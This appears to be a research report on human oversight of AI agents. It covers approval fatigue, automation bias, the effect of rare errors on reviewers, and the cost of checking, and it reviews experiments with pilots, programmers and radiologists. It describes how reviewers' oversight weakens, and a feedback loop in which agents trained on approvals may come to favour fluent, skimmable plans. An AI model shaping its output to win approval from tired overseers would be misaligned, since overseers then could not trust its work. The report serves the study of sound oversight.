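# Designing for calibrated trust rather than comfort in human oversight of AI

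## Calibrated trust, comfort and how oversight is measured

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system does, checks its output, and can correct or stop it. Laws and company policies rely heavily on it. The European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems and expects overseers to stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on them, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

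In practice, human oversight often consists of answering permission requests. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, proposes to edit a file, run a command or send a message, and the software waits until a person clicks "allow" or "deny". Nearly every proposal is fine, and the person is there to catch the few bad ones scattered among them. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who answer prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a decline that researchers call approval fatigue. To answer carefully, a user would have to keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier steps and the likely consequences of the proposed step, using logs that grow faster than anyone can read them.

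Engineers dealt with this kind of job long before language models. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines supervisory control as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Its examples are power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems. A Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) text divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. In this report, a reviewer is anyone who supervises an automated system and may accept, correct or stop what it does, such as a pilot or a programmer with a coding agent.

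### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Researchers on automation distinguish trust from reliance, though in everyday speech the two mean much the same thing. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, whatever one feels about it. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may doubt a tool but use it anyway because a deadline is close. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people also rely on a system to reduce their workload, or just to find out what it can do.

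Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants, and distrust is less. The usual names for the corresponding failures of behaviour, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

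Parasuraman and Riley also described a category called abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so the people who designed a reviewer's job may be partly at fault when the reviewer misses an error.

Complacency and automation bias are the two kinds of misuse that matter most for oversight. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. Automation bias affects particular decisions, and the psychologist Linda Skitka divided it into two errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or even when other information contradicts it. For example, a programmer might approve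 a harmful command because the agent recommended it. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, such as when a programmer overlooks a data leak because the agent's summary left it out.

Skill decay is the loss of ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. Unlike a complacent reviewer, who would find the error by looking, a reviewer whose skill has decayed misses it even when looking. Reminders to pay attention might help with complacency, but they cannot restore lost skill.

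### Why a correct average is not enough

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. On their graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it.

A person's trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability changes trust only a little. Specificity can be functional or temporal. Trust with high functional specificity attaches to a particular function or mode of the system, and trust with high temporal specificity follows changes in capability from moment to moment, including those caused by the situation.

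People can calibrate their trust to some extent. In laboratory studies that Lee and See review, operators who encountered a fault in one automatic controller lost trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. Pilots who knew that a predictor of aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between the predictor and the raw data.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. Reviewers A and B each reject 30, so both approve 97%. A rejects 9 of the dangerous actions, while B rejects only 1. The catch rate, which is the share of a system's errors that the reviewer detects and stops, is therefore 90% for A and 10% for B. A manager who looks only at approvals can't tell the two reviewers apart, even though B did little better than chance. Someone who rejected 30 actions at random would stop at least one dangerous action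 about one time in four.

Both reviewers may correctly believe that the agent is safe 99% of the time, but they differ in which actions they doubt. Suppose 900 of the actions are routine file edits, 1 of them dangerous, and the other 100 are commands that delete data or send it elsewhere, 9 of them dangerous. The agent is safe 99.9% of the time on edits and 91% of the time on commands. A skims the edits, reads every command, and makes all 30 rejections among the commands. B applies the 99% figure evenly and rejects an occasional request in either group. B's trust is right on average, but too low for the edits and far too high for the commands.

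### What each measure can show

Studies of oversight use five main measures: self-reported trust, acceptance rate, catch rate, false rejections and unaided performance. Many also report overall accuracy, which seems to summarize the others but can be badly misleading. The results for the 1,000 actions are as follows, with the addition of a third person who approves everything.

| Measure | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approves everything |
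|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported trust | could be the same for all three | could be the same for all three | could be the same for all three |
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Catch rate (of 10 dangerous actions) | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| False rejections (of 990 safe actions) | 21, or 2.1% | 29, or 2.9% | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.8% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Unaided performance | unknown | unknown | unknown |

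Self-reported trust, measured by questionnaire, shows how people feel about a system. It has some bearing on whether they will adopt the system, but it does not reliably predict what they do next. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI advice. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected more automation failures than low scorers did (53.4% against 18.7%). They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances.

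Skitka's data show more directly that people can doubt a machine and still rely on it to monitor for them. In one experiment, 80 students did a simulated flying task, some of them with an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering the red zone. The experimenters warned the students with the aid that it was imperfect. It announced 94% of events, but the students later estimated about 81%, so by this measure they undertrusted it. Yet of the six events the aid failed to announce, they missed 2.44 on average, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six.

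The acceptance rate is the easiest number to collect, because product logs already contain it, but the hardest to interpret. A 97% rate could come from an attentive reviewer checking an excellent agent or a bored reviewer approving a mediocre agent's work. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found two versions of this measure, each used in eight studies. One is how often people agree with the AI, and the other is how often they switch to its answer after first giving a different one. Neither records whether the advice was right. Ibrahim and colleagues note that agreement also doesn't distinguish people who defer to the AI from those who had already reached the same answer themselves.

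Overall accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies report, does take account of whether decisions are right, but when errors are rare a person can score well without looking. In the table, the person who approves everything scores higher than both reviewers. Skitka's experiment showed a milder form of the same pattern. Students with the aid gave more correct responses over all 100 events (88.67 against 83.68) but missed far more of the events that depended on their own vigilance. That trade may be good when a miss does little harm, as with a gauge in a student experiment, but it probably is not when the miss is a command that wipes a database.

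The catch rate measures what oversight is meant to do, which is catch errors. Thirteen of the studies in the review measured the reverse, over-reliance, which is how often people accept wrong advice. The catch rate should be reported with false rejections, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is useless. Both measures also require knowing which items were bad. In live work nobody knows this, because an error that everyone missed doesn't appear in the log. One remedy is the seeded error, a known error that an organisation plants among real cases to measure or maintain its reviewers' attention. Small samples also make the catch rate imprecise. Nine catches out of ten are statistically compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

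To refine these measures, 20 of the 22 laboratory studies had participants give their own answer, see the AI's, and then choose whether to revise. This lets researchers measure how often people who started out right held firm against wrong advice (relative self-reliance) and how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice (relative AI reliance). These measures separate good judgement from chance agreement with the AI. But participants who have already committed to an answer have done some thinking, whereas a reviewer at a permission prompt sees the agent's proposal first, so the results may overstate how well people judge AI advice in ordinary use. They may also be a poor guide to experts, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants.

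The older measures fit chatbots poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a long answer can be partly right, that influence builds up over many turns, and that advice about a career or a relationship can't be checked against a known correct answer. Permission requests fit these measures better because the reviewer approves or rejects a specific action. But an action that looks harmless by itself can still do damage as one step of a longer plan.

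Unaided performance is what a person can do with the system switched off. It is the measure to use for skill decay, and it requires a baseline, either from the same people earlier or from a comparable group who never had the tool. It does not show whether reviewers check the system's output, since a surgeon or programmer can keep their skill and still approve without reading.

### Comfort as a different goal

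Comfort means that a product causes its user little effort, interruption or doubt. A designer who aims for comfort therefore wants fewer prompts and a smoother experience. Calibrated trust requires users to doubt the system where it makes errors, so designing for it sometimes means creating doubt. Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

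They had reason to insist on this, because an interface can raise trust without making the system behind it any more reliable. They cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as quick responses, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. People relied more on a system that pointed out targets when the images were more realistic, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users prefer more flattering chatbots and trust them more.

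The two goals often coincide, most clearly when a system reduces false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers ignore how rare the real condition is. Suppose a warning system flags 9 of the 10 dangerous actions in the example and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 safe ones. The reviewer gets about 50 false warnings along with 9 true ones, and soon learns to dismiss warnings. If the system wrongly flags only 1% of safe actions, there are about 10 false warnings for the same 9 true ones. The system is then more pleasant to work with, and each warning deserves more attention. A display can also show reliability without an extra step. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, screen brightness showed how reliable each source was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight.

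Calibrated trust and comfort conflict when catching an error takes effort the user would rather avoid. Designers use "friction" for steps that deliberately slow the user down, and "cognitive forcing function" for more demanding ones, such as having people decide before they see the AI's answer. How much friction is worthwhile depends on the case. Dropping the prompts for the 900 file edits would spare Reviewer A nine-tenths of the clicks and let no additional dangerous edits through, since A missed the only one anyway. Dropping the prompts for the 100 commands as well would be more comfortable, but all nine dangerous commands would run.

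## Theory: why reliable automation weakens its supervisor

Reviewer A can safely skim the file edits only while still able to recognise a dangerous command. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation tends to take this kind of ability away from the people who supervise it, and that better automation can make the problem worse. Her five-page paper is mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. It draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

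### What the machine leaves to the person

The argument starts with a designer who regards human operators as slow and unreliable, and so automates every task that engineers know how to automate. The operator gets the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. Usually these are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one after a long period of monitoring. This also makes diagnosis harder, because an odd reading could mean either a fault in the plant or a clumsy adjustment by the operator. And operators usually have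 to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Knowledge of how the process works fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills. Programmers who learned to program before coding agents existed may be in the same position as those earlier operators.

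Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge also thought that people could not monitor well. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that if the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't verify those decisions as they happen and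 can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Not all of this applies to someone who approves an AI agent's actions. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a permission prompt can wait while the person thinks, and Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they had time. A programmer can spend 15 minutes studying a project before approving a risky command. But the check then takes 15 minutes longer than it would for a programmer who had written the code.

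Most of Bainbridge's remedies require more effort from operators and their employers. They include some hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She also wanted machines to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault, so operators may not notice the fault until it is too late. She suspected that operators might learn less from a very clear display because they wouldn't have to think about what it showed, but this was only speculation from research on memory. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

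### Attention moves to other tasks

Bainbridge's point about vigilance applies even to a person with nothing else to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Suppose an operator steers by hand while an automatic system controls the engine. Steering goes wrong within seconds if neglected, while the engine nearly always runs well without help, so the operator's attention moves to the steering and stays there.

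People who use AI agents often create these conditions on purpose. They hand a task to an agent so they can work on something else, and the agent's permission requests then interrupt that work.

Experts became complacent as well as novices, and simple practice did not prevent this. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias depends on processes of attention similar to those behind complacency. Neither training nor instructions prevented the bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Similarly, Skitka's students missed events even though the experimenters had warned them that their aid was imperfect. Simply reminding reviewers to be careful is therefore unlikely to help much.

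### Why people miss rare errors

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare, even if the reviewer looks at every item. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates two factors behind a miss. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct output. The decision threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence of an error the person requires before reporting one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs.

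Suppose a reviewer gives each action a suspicion score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for safe actions and 2 for dangerous ones. The distance between the two averages is the reviewer's sensitivity, or ability to tell dangerous actions from safe ones. A reviewer who rejects everything that scores above 1 misses 16% of the dangerous actions and wrongly rejects 16% of the safe ones. If the threshold rises to 2, the reviewer misses 50% of the dangerous actions and wrongly rejects only 2% of the safe ones, even though sensitivity has not changed.

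Where the threshold should be depends on how rare the dangerous actions are and how bad it is to miss one. If s is the sensitivity, p the share of actions that are dangerous, and k how many times worse a miss is than a false rejection, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

threshold = s/2 + ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / s

When half of all actions are dangerous and a miss is as bad as a false rejection, the best threshold is 1. When only one action in a hundred is dangerous, it rises to 3.3, and the reviewer then misses 90% of the dangerous ones. For the best threshold to return to 1, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad as a false rejection. Missing an action that deletes a database is easily that bad, but a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will not take the difference in harm into account.

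In experiments, people raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in simulated baggage. Each comparison had one condition with rare targets, mostly in 2–5% of images, and one with targets in about half the images. The threshold was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity differed by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Miss rates in this literature rise from about 10% to 30–40% when only the rarity of targets changes.

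Professionals show the effect too. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between them and novices, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security officers showed it. The same paper describes a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%. It attributes some of these misses to habit, since people who keep answering "absent" begin to give that answer too soon. Reviewers who click "allow" all day could plausibly make the same mistake.

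The average shift of 1.8 may be too high for live oversight. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects. The shift was also larger when participants learned after each image whether they had been right, feedback that reviewers of AI often don't get. In one experiment on spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback. In some tasks where people sorted items one at a time, those without feedback instead applied the rare category more freely. Permission requests probably fall between having feedback and having none, because an approval looks correct if the action causes no visible trouble, even if it did hidden damage.

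Adding reviewers may not solve the problem, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgements of an image usually reduced both misses and false alarms. It did not reduce misses when only 10% of the images contained a target, because in one of the studies individuals were already missing more than half of the targets.

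### When a check is worth making

A reviewer who checks less is not necessarily making a mistake. Let p be the chance that an item contains an error, d the chance that a check finds it, L the loss the reviewer bears if the error gets through, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the reviewer expects to lose p × L. With a check, the reviewer pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L, because some errors escape. The check therefore pays when:

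p × d × L > c

This leaves out the time lost to repairing errors and to rejecting good work by mistake. Suppose a check finds 60% of errors (d = 0.6) and takes 2 minutes, and each missed error loses the reviewer 100 minutes. The table shows what a reviewer who follows the rule does as the system improves.

| Chance of error (p) | Value of a check | Does the reviewer check? | Errors per 1,000 items | Missed errors | Reviewer's total cost |
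|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 minutes | Yes | 50 | 20 | 4,000 minutes |
| 1/40 | 1.5 minutes | No | 25 | 25 | 2,500 minutes |
| 1/200 | 0.3 minutes | No | 5 | 5 | 500 minutes |

When the error rate falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, the reviewer stops checking and the catch rate drops from 60% to zero. Yet missed errors fall from 20 to 5 per 1,000, and the reviewer saves 3,500 minutes. Continuing to check would have caught 3 more errors but taken 2,000 minutes. By this standard the reviewer is right to stop, and a manager who saw only the catch rate would be misled.

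The row for 1 in 40 is more worrying. The system makes half as many errors as before, but more errors get through because the reviewer no longer catches any. The reviewer is still better off because they save time, but anyone else whom the errors harm is worse off than with the less reliable system.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, analyses a worker who can choose how long to check, not only whether to. Each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error than the one before. As the AI improves, a worker who knows its true error rate shortens the checks, so the work gets faster but the same number of errors gets through, until checking is no longer worth the time. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and dealing with a missed one takes 600, that point comes when the error rate falls to about 0.85%. People don't do this algebra, but Lijo cites a 2023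 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which participants did weigh the effort of checking against the stakes.

The rule includes only the reviewer's own loss. Suppose that each error also takes up 10,000 minutes of other people's time. At an error rate of 1 in 200, the 2-minute check is then worth 30 minutes to those people but only 0.3 minutes to the reviewer, who skips it. An employer can raise L by holding reviewers accountable for the errors they miss. A designer can make checks quicker. If a better display cut the check from 2 minutes to 15 seconds and the check still found 60% of errors, it would take less time than the 0.3 minutes it is worth to the reviewer, and the product would also be more comfortable to use. The vendor has much of the control over how long a check takes but may bear none of the loss from errors.

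The reviewer also has to know p. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses about 33 once missed errors are counted. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers that checked figures in financial briefs, with the costs written into their instructions. When told that 3% of drafts contained an error, although 30% did, the reviewers skipped checking entirely in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, they let none through. The result confirms the logic for a reviewer that follows stated costs, but it is not evidence about people.

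Estimating the error rate p requires checking drafts. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors. A reviewer who has stopped checking collects no such evidence and may not notice if the next version of the system is worse.

Bainbridge's argument and the research on attention both bear on this calculation. Competing tasks raise c, because the two minutes spent on a check are taken from other work, and losing track of what the system is doing raises it too. Lack of practice lowers d. Suppose the system performs so well that the reviewer stops checking for a year, after which a check finds only 30% of errors. If the system then returns to its old error rate of 1 in 20, a check is worth 1.5 minutes, less than the two it takes, so the reviewer doesn't resume checking. All 50 errors per 1,000 get through, compared with 20 at the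 start.

### Does overseeing AI agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "Oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that using agents wears down the situation awareness, judgement and skill that a person needs to catch an agent's errors. They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers can use approvals as a sign of success when they evaluate and retrain an agent, but a tired reviewer approves plans that merely sound fluent. Without any developer intending it, training can then come to favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next review even shallower.

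Much of this theory is inference from older automation. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that search engine users judge documents, while agent users are asked to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This seems a fair distinction. They also say that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt, and that reports of cognitive decline are already emerging. For these reports they cite a programmer's blog post, a doctor's newsletter, an anonymous Reddit post and a study that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with an AI assistant. None of these sources measured whether anyone became worse at catching an agent's errors. The before-and-after study of endoscopists that they cite elsewhere is stronger evidence, since it at least concerns performance at work.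 They call the feedback loop "potential" and ask for more empirical research.

Their slogan also treats all oversight alike. In Bainbridge's account, operators lose skill because they no longer do the task. A reviewer who reads an agent's code closely, works out what it should have done and rejects the bad parts still practises much of the skill. Theory therefore better supports a narrower claim, that people become worse overseers when they delegate a task and approve the results passively. Close review might slow the decline or even prevent it.

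An experiment lasting several months could test both claims. Researchers would assign some programmers to work without an agent, some to use one and review its work closely, and the rest to use one and approve its work as they pleased. At the start and the end, everyone would look for the same number of planted errors and do some work unaided. If the close reviewers' performance declined no more than that of the programmers without an agent, oversight would not in itself degrade the overseer. If the casual approvers' performance declined no more either, the narrower claim would also be wrong.

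The experiment should include a session in which errors are common, to explain any fall in the reviewers' catch rate. If the rate recovers in that session, the reviewers had raised their threshold for reporting an error but kept their skill. If it stays low, they have probably lost some ability to tell good work from bad. A raised threshold is easier to correct than lost skill. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report a target even after targets became rare again. A short burst seems unlikely to restore skill lost over years without practice.

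Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, but review times alone would not show that oversight has weakened, because experienced reviewers may simply have become quicker. The test for the feedback loop is whether agents trained on approvals get more of them without making fewer errors.

Even if all these mechanisms are real, theory does not show how large their effects are, and the size can determine whether a reviewer checks at all. When 1 item in 20 contains an error, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer in the example as long as d stays above 0.4. A reviewer whose d slips from 0.6 to 0.5 keeps checking and misses 25 errors per 1,000 items instead of 20. If d slips to 0.35, the reviewer stops checking and misses all 50. Bainbridge gives no figure for how fast skill fades, and a shift measured on baggage images may not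 be the same for code review. Measured catch rates and tests of unaided skill are needed to show which of these reviewers is more typical.

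## Laboratory experiments on missed errors

In a laboratory, researchers can directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, because they plant the errors themselves. They can also randomly assign people to different systems to find out whether a particular feature makes reviewers miss more errors.

### Steady reliability and divided attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people worked on a simulated flight for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the gauges for malfunctions.

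*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report from the same laboratory, describes this procedure in detail for 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the automatic system detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The researchers asked people to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but told them that the system was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

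For some participants, the system detected the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels. The two groups therefore had the same number of failures to catch, on average, until the last 20 minutes, when the researchers switched the automatic system off for everyone.

Both groups performed about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, people with the alternating system caught significantly more failures in every block. Their catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with the constant system stayed low. When the automatic system shut down completely, people used to constant reliability improved but still did worse than the other group.

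The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that people form when they first meet something and that hardens if they keep meeting it in the same form. A system that always performs equally well gives its reviewer no reason to reconsider. The experiment did not measure mindset, however, and the alternating system's bad spells may instead have given people practice at catching failures. But people whose system missed 7 of 16 malfunctions in every block also had plenty of practice, and they did no better than those whose system missed only 2. With four subgroups drawn from 24 people, though, the experiment could have detected only a large difference between these subgroups.

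An AI agent that performs equally well for weeks resembles the system with constant reliability more than the one whose reliability alternated, but the comparison holds only for a reviewer who is also busy with something else. When Parasuraman and his colleagues made monitoring the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. In a 1989 report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, participants watched simulated air traffic, some with a computer aid meant to detect possible conflicts between aircraft. Those with the aid detected the conflicts it missed about as well as those without it. The description suggests that participants had nothing else to do, in which case the two results agree.

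### Adding a second person

An organisation that worries about missed errors might assign two people to watch. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). According to Skitka's NASA report, 144 students did the simulated flying task from her other experiment, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted.

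On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the second person helped much less than they would have if the errors were independent.

Skitka's report discusses social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort when they share a responsibility. The experiment can't separate the effect of social loafing from that of the multiplication problems, which took up the co-pilot's attention much as the joystick took up the pilot's. A second reviewer might help more than the co-pilot did if they had no other work and decided without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

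The experiment also complicates the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training does not prevent automation bias. Students who learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students who were told only that they could check the aid. Neither telling students that they had to check nor adding the word "Verify" to every message made a significant difference. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. People have nothing to prompt a check when the aid fails to announce an event, as they do when it gives a wrong instruction. Training might likewise help reviewers question what an agent proposes but do less to help them notice what it leaves out.

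### Programmers who check and still miss

Skitka's students could find an error by glancing at a gauge, but finding an error in a program takes reasoning, so a reviewer can work at it for several minutes and still fail. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people aged 19 to 35 who could program in Python, most at an intermediate level. Each used an AI coding agent for six short tasks, such as working out what members owed after charges and refunds.

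The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions described these checks as covering only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

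In the billing task, for example, the silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The researchers obtained usable results for 71 silent-defect tasks. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of them, a catch rate of 39%.

| What the participant did | Silent-defect tasks |
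|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Only 6 of the 43 misses came from people who did no checking of their own. More than half came from people who checked but never asked what could go wrong in that task. Some asked the agent to check its own work. A company that logged how often its programmers ran tests or reread requirements would have counted most of these failed reviews as diligent.

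The programmers' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. These ratings were useful for comparing one person's reviews with each other, but people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than those who rated themselves lower.

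Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Anyone who found a defect then had to spend time repairing it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have led participants to catch the defects they missed. Participants also spent longer on the task with the lowest catch rate (8.7 minutes) than on the one with the highest (6.1 minutes).

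More skilled programmers caught more of the silent defects. Beginners caught 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. However, participants rated their own skill, and only six rated themselves as beginners and seven as advanced. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with the catch rate. These results fit Bainbridge's view that supervising a task takes much the same skill as doing it. If so, a company can't make up for a reviewer's lost programming skill by giving them more practice with the agent.

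Visible failures may have made people briefly more alert. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may be enough to restore trust. However, participants caught about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen back only to about 40%. The 9.1% figure comes from just six people, and 1 catch in 11 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 41%. It is therefore too early to say how quickly alertness fades, or whether success makes people less careful than they were at the start.

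The catch rate also rose from 27.8% in the first three tasks to 51.4% in the last three, after participants had seen the results of their first three solutions. They were no more likely than before to check the code, but their checks were better targeted. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect a trap. Everyone saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this feedback from that of practice. People who approve an agent's work in ordinary life seldom get such feedback, so the first-round figure is the better guide to how they would do.

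Differences between the tasks were larger still. Nine of 12 people found the billing defect, but only 1 of 12 noticed that a scheduling program wrongly merged back-to-back classes, yet average confidence on the scheduling task was 4.08 out of 5. The overall catch rate of 39% therefore depends as much on the six defects the researchers chose as on the programmers. The same people could have caught 10% or 70% of a different set of defects. The gap between confidence and success probably generalizes better, because it appeared on both easy and hard tasks.

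### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice also affects doctors, despite their years of training and professional duty to be careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to establish the product's credibility. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

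| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

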